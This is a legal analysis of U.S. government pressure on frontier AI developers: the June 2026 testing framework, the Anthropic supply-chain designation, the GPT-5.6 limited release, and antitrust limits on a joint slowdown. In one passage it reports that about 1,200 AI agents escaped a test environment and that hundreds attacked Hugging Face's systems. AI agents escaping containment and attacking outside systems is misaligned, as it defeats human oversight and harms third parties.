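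A reviewer should find out what the company would lose by refusing, who would decide whether it suffers that loss, and what power that person would be using. The reviewer should then compare how the company would be treated if it refused with how it would have been treated if the offer had never been made. For example, an inspector who visits every factory in a district is not punishing an owner who declined a voluntary program by visiting his factory too. The visit looks much more like a penalty if the inspector would otherwise have visited only one factory in ten.

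### The "cooperative" workplace-safety program

The leading case on this problem is *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999), in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program. OSHA had put about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces on a list for comprehensive inspection before the end of 1999. An employer that joined the "Cooperative Compliance Program" would come off the list, and its chance of an inspection would fall by 70 to 90%.

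In return, the employer had to meet eight requirements. The most important was a comprehensive safety program, with regular self-inspections, investigations of near misses and a way for workers to complain without reprisal. OSHA made clear that, besides obeying the law, employers had to comply in general with "voluntary standards", industry practices and even their suppliers' safety recommendations.

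OSHA had some evidence that this worked. Companies in a Maine pilot project had cut serious injuries by 70%, according to Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999). The news report *DOL defends partnership program in court* said that more than 10,000 of the 12,000 employers invited, or 87%, had accepted.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued and won. OSHA argued that nobody had to join the program because employers that stayed out faced only an inspection, not a legal penalty. Judge Douglas Ginsburg called the program's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". He reasoned that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine, which OSHA had not denied, and that the agency was openly using its power to inspect as leverage.

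That made the program a legislative rule, which OSHA could not adopt without public notice and comment. OSHA argued that the program was exempt as a procedural rule. Ginsburg thought this argument might have worked if employers had only been replacing a government inspection with an equivalent one of their own, but the program required more than existing law did. OSHA also argued that the program was exempt as a statement of policy, but Ginsburg rejected this because the agency had already decided to inspect every employer that stayed out and had left its inspectors no discretion.

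Judge Laurence Silberman dissented only because he thought the challengers should have started in a lower court, and he agreed with the rest of the ruling. The employers had won the right to comment on the program, but OSHA could still adopt the same program after taking comments.

The 87% acceptance rate did not help OSHA, because most employers will join a program if they are certain to be inspected otherwise. By the same reasoning, if every frontier developer took part in the government's testing, that would be little evidence that they did so voluntarily.

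The closest equivalent in AI would be a written Commerce Department policy of opening an export-control review of every frontier model whose developer had skipped testing. A policy of considering testing as one factor among several would be safer. But the comment requirement does not cover military or foreign affairs functions, and Congress has separately exempted most export-control decisions from it. A court could therefore find that the first policy was in effect a requirement and still not order the department to take comments. The developer would then have to argue that export-control law did not authorize the policy.

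### Federal contracts as leverage

Courts are more tolerant when a company that refuses would lose a government contract, because no company has a right to sell to the government.

President Carter's 1978 wage and price program was voluntary for the economy as a whole. Employers were to hold annual pay rises to 7%, and companies were to raise prices half a percentage point more slowly than they recently had. Officials would publish the names of companies that did not comply. Companies with large federal contracts had to certify their compliance, and they could also lose those contracts and future government business if they broke the limits. The contract requirements covered about $50 billion in federal purchasing, or 65 to 70% of the total.

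The General Accounting Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered the program a few months before the courts did. In *Administration's Anti-Inflation Program as Applied to Government Procurement* (1979), it advised that the president could not impose mandatory wage and price controls without legislation, and that no statute then in force authorized them. Labor unions sued, and a trial judge agreed that the program was mandatory.

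The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision six to three in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright accepted that any denial of a benefit is a kind of sanction. But he did not find the coercion and enforceable duty that make a requirement legally mandatory, since companies could decline government work and the order provided for no fines or injunctions. Judges McGowan and Leventhal, who had disagreed with each other about the steel import letters five years earlier, both joined his opinion.

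Wright still relied on a statute, the 1949 purchasing law known as the Procurement Act. He thought the program fell within it because lower prices and wages would probably save the government money. He added that the ruling was not a "blank check" because it required this close connection to purchasing.

Whether an AI audit meets this test could depend on what the government is buying. A tax agency that wants a model to process returns has an obvious interest in whether the model leaks them, so it can demand a security audit. It would be harder to justify requiring the developer to audit every model it sells for biological risks, including models that no agency will ever use. The government might reply that a disaster would be expensive for taxpayers, but that reasoning would allow almost any safety rule to pass the test.

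In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the same court blocked President Clinton's order against companies that permanently replaced strikers, because the order conflicted with existing labor law. The order covered every federal contract above $100,000. Federal purchasing then came to more than $400 billion a year, about 6.5% of the economy, and contractors and subcontractors employed 22% of the labor force. A bill to ban permanent replacements, introduced in the Senate in 1993, had failed to pass, and the order would have achieved much of what the bill's supporters wanted.

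In its request for a rehearing, the government defended a reading of the Procurement Act that would let the president's purchasing orders override other statutes. The judges denied the request in an opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that called this reading "quite far-fetched" and said it would raise serious questions about how much power Congress had delegated.

*Reich* is probably less of an obstacle to an AI audit condition than *Kahn*, because no federal statute protects a developer's freedom to release a model without an audit in the way that labor law protected an employer's freedom to hire replacement workers. The government's main difficulty would be showing that the audit was sufficiently related to its purchases.

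Tillipman (2026) explains in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that purchasing rules can also tighten without any announcement. An agency might first give bidders extra credit if their models have gone through government testing, and later refuse bids from companies whose models have not. A federal program for approving cloud services similarly began as guidance from the White House budget office, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and eventually became part of a statute. These rules can affect even a developer with no federal contract, because a contractor that builds a product on its model may have to pass the government's terms on to it.

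Tillipman describes what agencies could do with the June framework but does not show that they have done it. Her argument is persuasive as a forecast, since every major American developer wants federal business. However, such a condition is easier to defend legally than a threat to block a release, as long as it concerns what the agency is buying.

### Threats aimed at speech

The First Amendment also limits officials even when they have a valid power to use. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Maria Vullo's conduct as New York's chief insurance and banking regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance, and some of the policies broke New York law, for example by covering intentional crimes.

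According to the NRA, Vullo told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's allegedly agreed, and in return she agreed to limit her enforcement to business with the NRA. The justices had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. They held unanimously that the NRA could sue, because an official may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone's speech for her.

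A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, a person could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the four factors lower courts consider: the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The illegality of some of the insurance was not a defense for Vullo, and it did not matter whether Lloyd's saw her offer as a threat or an inducement. A promise of leniency can therefore be coercive too.

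This rule protects speech, not business decisions in general. If an official threatens to restrict a model's export unless its developer fixes a security flaw, the developer may have a claim under export-control law, but the threat alone does not violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled how far a model, or the text it produces, counts as its developer's speech. A developer would have a much stronger First Amendment claim if officials threatened it for criticizing the administration, or pressed it to change a model's answers about an election.

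### The June order and its unpublished framework

The June order contains no penalty for a developer that stays out of its voluntary framework. Under Section 3(b), officials must design the framework so that developers can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public might wait more than 30 days.

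A developer can decline to hand over a model, but it may not be able to keep the model from being designated as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and Tillipman points out that the order does not make that decision depend on a request from the developer.

Industry had worried about licensing from the start. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. The White House scheduled a signing ceremony in May and canceled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, previously the president's adviser on AI, had called that morning to raise the concern that voluntary review could turn into a licensing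 regime. The final order cut the draft's early-access period from 90 days to 30.

Section 3(c) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, partly addresses the worry about mandatory licensing. Its disclaimer begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* describes the disclaimer as covering the whole order, but the text refers only to the section. More importantly, the disclaimer bars officials from using section 3 as a source of licensing power but does not rule out licensing under another law, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing powers untouched.

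*Kahn* depended partly on a similar sentence in the statute that created Carter's wage and price council, which provided that "nothing in this Act" authorized mandatory economic controls. Wright thought the sentence was irrelevant to the contract rules because Carter had based them on the Procurement Act. The Commerce Department could likewise argue that section 3(c) is irrelevant to export controls because they rest on a separate legal authority.

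Officials finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on 4 August, the day of a White House briefing for the industry.

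The framework was still secret in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders could not determine.

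This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether participation is voluntary. The framework might confirm that a company can leave at any time, or it might direct officials to consider export controls against one that does. A small developer that was not at the August briefing cannot weigh the disadvantages of joining against those of staying out.

The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret. If they leaked, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn something from them. That reason does not apply to the length of a review or to what happens to a company that declines. Federal law generally prevents an agency from penalizing someone under a rule that it should have published but did not, unless the person actually knew of the rule. Properly classified material is exempt, so the government would have to show that the classification was justified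 before it could safely rely on secret terms against an outsider.

### Anthropic's June suspension and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. They returned on 1 July, as Conner recounts. The 19-day withdrawal was not voluntary. The department used a formal legal power, although its authority to do so is open to question.

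But the suspension was not a penalty for refusing the framework, which officials did not finish for another seven weeks. The suspension is relevant mainly for what other developers could learn from it.

On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The chronology comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

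OpenAI described a request, and neither statement mentions a threat. In the steel case, the D.C. Circuit allowed presidents to make requests while hinting that they might otherwise use their powers. But McGowan meant powers that a president actually had or would ask Congress to grant. If export-control law allowed the department to block GPT-5.6, a limited release was a milder alternative that both sides could sensibly accept. If it did not, OpenAI may have delayed its product to avoid an unlawful order. The company had good reason to agree in either case, because fighting such an order in court could easily have taken longer than the 12 days between the limited release and the reported approval.

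The workplace-safety case would be difficult to apply here. OSHA had a written policy for thousands of employers, while officials made this request to one company about one model. If they made similar requests for each major release, a challenger could argue that they were following an unwritten rule, but would have to prove that the rule existed.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Developers had already seen what could happen to a company in a dispute with the government. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department demanded "all lawful use" of the company's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department ordered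 Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, as described in the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

The designation went beyond the department's own contract and also affected Anthropic's sales to other companies that do defense work. If the department had only ended the contract, this would have been an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller.

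The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The statute behind it, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this did not describe a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In her words, officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

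On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, as the chance that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

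For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defense contractors to keep complying with it. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's decision.

If anything, the government was objecting to a developer's own safety limits in this dispute, which was not about safety testing. The dispute still affects how a developer might weigh an official's request, because a court has now confirmed that the Defense Department can do more to a supplier than decline to buy from it. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work a day after the administration moved against Anthropic. But this power is limited to protecting the government's own supply chain, and officials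 could not use it to keep a model from ordinary customers.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptographic methods.

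On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

This is the best public evidence that developers can decline a request from a security agency. It is not conclusive, because the companies did part of what the agency presumably wanted, and it is too early to know whether officials will respond. Officials would take a greater legal risk by responding here than they would over a request to delay a product, because publishing research is speech, and a threat to punish a company for it could lead to a claim under *Vullo*. The government could defend itself more easily if it sought only to keep secret the details that would let criminals read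 private messages.

### Licensing or cooperation

The five episodes come out differently when a reviewer asks what refusal would have cost:

| Episode | Cost of refusing | Who decides | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | None in the order; the framework's terms are secret | Unknown | None in section 3; agencies keep their other powers |
| Suspension of Anthropic's models | Not a request, so refusal would have meant breaking an order | Commerce Department | Export-control law, whose reach is disputed |
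| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None stated; possibly a similar suspension | Probably the Commerce Department | Probably the same law |
| Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" | The contract, and sales to companies for their defense work | Secretary of War | Two procurement statutes, one of which a court held did not apply |
| Pause in cryptography research | None known | Unknown | None publicly cited |

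The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, argues that the government's actions add up to a licensing system. In its view, the administration now determines what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. Its best example is GPT-5.6, whose developer had a finished product but waited for officials to agree before releasing it widely, roughly as a company would under a licensing law. The institute warns that, without published standards, a president could hypothetically hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

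Similar worries come from people with less reason to oppose the administration. The law-firm article on Mondaq advised developers that participation might prove close to mandatory in practice, because refusal could bring national-security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. (Conner, whose October article also uses the phrase "de facto licensing", wrote the Center for American Progress analysis too, so the two should not count as independent opinions.)

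The administration can answer that it has combined a voluntary program with powers Congress had already given it. The order does not require developers to submit models, and export controls and supply-chain rules predate the framework. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Companies also had enough influence to shape the program. The 90-day period fell to 30 days after they objected, and Altman called the review of OpenAI's later Astra model "productive", according to CBS News.

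Frazier and Rozenshtein also made a practical case for a formal process. They thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response to the risks could be. Without it, they argued, the government would get access informally, on terms that changed from case to case, and would be more likely to overreact after an attack. They accepted that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one, and that officials who help choose trusted partners could favor some companies, but thought the benefits justified the risk.

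Praise from the companies is weak evidence for either side, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason to sound pleased. The administration's point about its existing powers is stronger, but it does not cover every use of them. For example, an official who can restrict exports to protect national security cannot use that power to make companies join an unrelated program. Keeping the framework secret also removes much of the advantage Frazier and Rozenshtein saw in a formal process, because outsiders still cannot tell what the terms are.

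On the public evidence, "licensing system" overstates the law but fairly describes what OpenAI experienced in June and July 2026. A licensing system would require permission for every covered release, and nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether the framework does. The most useful evidence would come from a developer releasing a covered model without taking part. The framework would look voluntary if officials did nothing, but a court would have grounds to treat it as a requirement if they found a reason to restrict that model and not similar ones. Because companies don't have to reveal whether they took part, such a case could occur without the public noticing.

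The Accord looks more voluntary than the GPT-5.6 delay. Its text sets no penalty for refusing, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing. Anthropic signed four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit, when it had strong reason to want better relations with the administration, but it had made similar promises in 2023 under a different president. Showing coercion would require evidence that an official had linked a signature to a contract, an export decision or the supply-chain dispute. Even then, the immediate legal effect would be small, because nobody can enforce the Accord against a company that changes its mind. The coercion would become important if officials later penalized a signatory for withdrawing, since they would then have to name the law that allowed the penalty.

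## What the agreement cannot change: antitrust law, state law and the duty to enforce statutes

The Accord is not a statute, so it cannot repeal or amend one. Developers that sign it voluntarily must still obey every law that applied to them before, including antitrust law and the laws of the states where they do business, as well as anything Congress enacts later. A company takes the greatest risk when it acts on an official's assurance that one of these laws does not apply to it.

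### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways courts decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that a court will not consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Violations can be crimes, and a business harmed by one can sue for three times its losses.

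A company that acts alone does not violate section 1. Anthropic could, for example, delay a model by three months on its own initiative, even if the delay harmed its customers. But it may break the law if it delays because OpenAI and Google have promised to do the same. Courts can infer an agreement, even if the companies signed nothing, when competitors go along with a plan that each knows the others have received.

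Competitors may write safety standards together, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to such work. They can still be liable if they use the process to keep out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its model code. They won 394 to 390. They said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) the Supreme Court held that one of them was not immune from a plastic manufacturer's antitrust suit. The six companies that signed the Accord could face a similar suit if they designed an audit that only a very large developer could pass.

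### Official encouragement and *Socony-Vacuum*

The president's written endorsement of a meeting does not by itself make the meeting legal. Oil companies claimed similar official support as a defense in the 1930s. Small refiners had more gasoline than they could store and were selling the surplus cheaply. In 1935 the major oil companies arranged for each of them to buy from particular refiners, known as its "dancing partners", which kept prices up across the Midwest. When the government prosecuted them, the companies replied that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. Those officials were carrying out the National Industrial Recovery Act, the same statute under which the poultry code in *Schechter* was issued.

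The Supreme Court ruled against the companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Justice William Douglas wrote that they would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the program. Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity, and the companies had not followed it. They had also continued the program after the recovery act lapsed.

The president's signature on the Accord is a more public form of encouragement, but it has the same weakness, because no statute makes a presidential signature a defense to an antitrust claim. The signature might still offer some protection from criminal charges. Prosecutors would be reluctant to charge companies for meetings the president had asked for, and a criminal defendant whom officials had misled about the law might have a due process defense. Neither would necessarily stop a smaller developer from suing for damages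 or a state attorney general from bringing a case.

Congress seems to have shared this view after the dispute over steel imports. In section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, it protected the foreign producers from antitrust liability for the limits they had accepted at the State Department's request. It would have had little reason to do so if the request had already protected them.

### Testing standards and limits on capability

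Developers can cooperate a good deal on safety without much antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies thought such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust problems if companies exchanged technical details, such as an attack's signature, and kept prices, costs and business plans to themselves. By the same reasoning, Google could warn Meta about a prompt that makes models give instructions for a weapon. The two could also develop a common test for that weakness, provided each decided independently how to respond to the results.

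Discussions of release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are riskier, because developers compete on all of these. Holland & Knight notes that the form of an agreement matters a great deal. A court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, while each company sets its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

OpenAI has proposed combining a standard with a limit. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports, which would leave each company free to compete. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further by proposing evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each limit would remain in place until developers could show adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick is perplexity,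 a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of picking the next word from ten equally likely ones, so a lower number indicates a stronger model.

An agreement on how to measure perplexity would be an ordinary technical standard. But if the main developers agreed not to train any model with a perplexity below five until all of them were satisfied with its safeguards, they would be holding back the quality of their product, since customers pay for capable models. OpenAI's practical argument for acting together is that a company that stopped alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. That is a sensible reason to want an agreement, but the agreement would remove the competition that creates this disadvantage.

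The developers' best defense would be that the limit is temporary and makes the product better, since an uncontrollable model is of little use. A court might also hesitate to call the limit illegal per se, because judges have little experience with such agreements. But *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would limit the developers' defense. The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer could therefore argue that its limit improves the market for models, but not that the world is safer when developers compete less.

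The government has also used antitrust law against joint work on a public danger. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association over a joint research program on pollution-control devices. It alleged that they had used the program to avoid competing to develop the devices and install them early. The companies settled without a trial, so the case set no legal precedent, but it shows that prosecutors may view an agreement that makes progress uniform as a way to avoid competition. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer with unusually good safeguards might have to wait for its rivals to accept them.

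Developers can avoid much of this risk by asking the government to impose the limit. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961) that competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. If Congress set the limit, a developer that obeyed it would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. This protection covers the campaign but would not cover an agreement among the companies to apply the limit while they waited for a vote.

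### The request for an exemption

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for government help with "legally challenging" forms of coordination, including possible waivers of antitrust restrictions. He suggested that developers in democratic countries could agree on safety checks for particular capabilities, and perhaps on limits to the computing power used in training or to the use of AI to improve AI. His main example of the danger was an incident in July. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and that hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

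Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as a narrow waiver for work on safety, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

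Antitrust officials from both parties were unimpressed by the request for an exemption, and Mondaq collects their replies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left enough room for work on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

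These replies are right about shared tests and warnings, but they do not help with a joint slowdown, which was the harder part of the request. Kanter probably intended that limit, since he objects to protecting what enforcers see as a cartel, but the replies therefore offer little to someone who believes that the July incident justifies a slowdown.

As a middle course, the agencies could explain what they will and will not challenge. Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral in July 2026, reported that the agencies had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one. By September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. A developer can also ask the department for a business review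 letter, in which officials state whether they currently intend to challenge a specific plan.

Most antitrust experts who responded to a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against other social benefits. But guidance only describes what the agencies plan to do. Courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state officials, so it could not make a joint limit on capability legally safe.

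Only Congress can grant an antitrust exemption that protects companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one during work on the annual defense bill earlier in the year. A motion to open Senate debate on the bill then failed in July by 50 votes to 46, and the Senate had still not taken up the bill in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

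Congress has written such an exemption before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures without violating antitrust law, but does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets. The Act's authorities run through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the House has voted to extend them to 2035.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

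Title VII of the Defense Production Act offers another route to antitrust protection, through voluntary agreements that serve national defense. The steps come from section 708 itself and from Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it.
2. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, consults industry and other interested groups about an agreement. An official who acts for the president needs the attorney general's approval first.
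3. The government publishes notice of the meetings and normally holds them in public, unless defense or confidentiality requires otherwise.
4. The sponsoring official approves the text and certifies that the agreement is necessary for national defense.
5. The attorney general consults the FTC's chairman and decides whether a less restrictive agreement, or none at all, could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement cannot take effect unless the answer is no.
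6. The companies carry out the agreement under federal monitoring, and the attorney general reports on it each year. It expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows the agreement has a defense to civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under similar state laws. The company must prove that it stayed within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The defense also covers discussions held while developing an agreement that the president has initiated. No court has published a decision on the scope of these protections, so Mondaq advises companies not to coordinate until the government has approved an agreement that covers them.

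Section 708 is in force. Most of the Defense Production Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, but Congress exempted this section. The Trump administration has used the section for nuclear fuel and munitions. The munitions finding of 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, delegated the work to the secretary of defense and cited "fragile supply chains" among the problems.

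Nothing similar supports the Accord. Trump published no finding about AI under section 708, and a one-page joint statement does not replace the attorney general's decision. Because this procedure exists, it is harder after *Socony-Vacuum* for the companies to claim protection without using it.

Officials could start the process for AI now. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to test whether models can attack power grids would fit reasonably well. An agreement to limit general capability would be harder to justify, because the government has used section 708 to increase the supply of things the country needs, and a slowdown would reduce supply. The attorney general would also have to explain why shared testing and better security could not achieve the same purpose. Still, the statute refers to helping provide for the national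 defense and does not require more production, and a court might defer to a president who had evidence that stronger models were dangerous. Developers who want a joint slowdown would do better to seek this approval than to rely on the Accord, even though much of the process would be public.

### State law and international agreements

The Constitution makes itself, the statutes Congress passes under it, and treaties supreme over state law. A federal agency's rule can also displace state law if a statute gives the agency that power. An agreement between the president and six companies is none of these, so it does not override state law. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and a developer that ignored the requirement could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the Accord.

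International agreements can override state law, even without the Senate's consent. In 1999 California required insurers doing business there to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust victims and their heirs make claims. The following year President Clinton reached an agreement with Germany, which set up a fund with German companies to compensate victims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that California could not enforce its law. The agreement did not mention state disclosure laws, but the majority thought California was obstructing the president's policy of settling claims through cooperation rather than pressure.

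Five years later the Court made clear that a connection to foreign affairs does not always allow a president to override state law. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the treaties behind the ruling did not by themselves bind state courts, and that the president could not make them binding by memorandum. It described cases like *Garamendi* as resting on presidents' long practice of settling claims with foreign governments, in which Congress had acquiesced.

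The Accord has a weaker claim to displace state law than Bush's memorandum did, because no foreign government took part and no treaty supports it. If the United States and Britain agreed to accept each other's safety tests, a developer could at least argue under *Garamendi* that a state must not obstruct the arrangement, though *Medellín* would still be a serious obstacle.

Federal dealings with a private company can occasionally limit state law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a military contractor liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. This defense might protect a developer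 that built a model to the Navy's detailed specifications, but probably not one whose model CAISI had only tested, and the Accord does not specify any design.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

President Trump had already tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order. He signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that the order did not preempt any state law, and could not have done so. It directed federal officials to use other methods:

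| Instruction | What officials could do | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Create a litigation task force | Sue states in federal court | They still needed a constitutional provision or federal law that the state had violated |
| List "onerous" state laws | Identify targets for lawsuits and funding decisions | A place on the list did not make a law invalid |
| Withhold grants | Put financial pressure on states | Congress controls the terms of federal spending |
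| Ask two commissions to act | Consider a federal transparency standard and issue guidance on deception | Neither could exceed the power its statutes gave it |
| Draft legislation | Recommend preemption to Congress | Congress had to pass it |

The task force's most likely constitutional argument was that state AI laws burden commerce between states too heavily. Bullock thought this argument would probably fail against the best-known laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that affected farmers across the country, because it did not favor California's own producers. A state that requires every large developer to publish a safety plan does not favor local companies either. The argument would be much stronger if the state exempted developers headquartered there.

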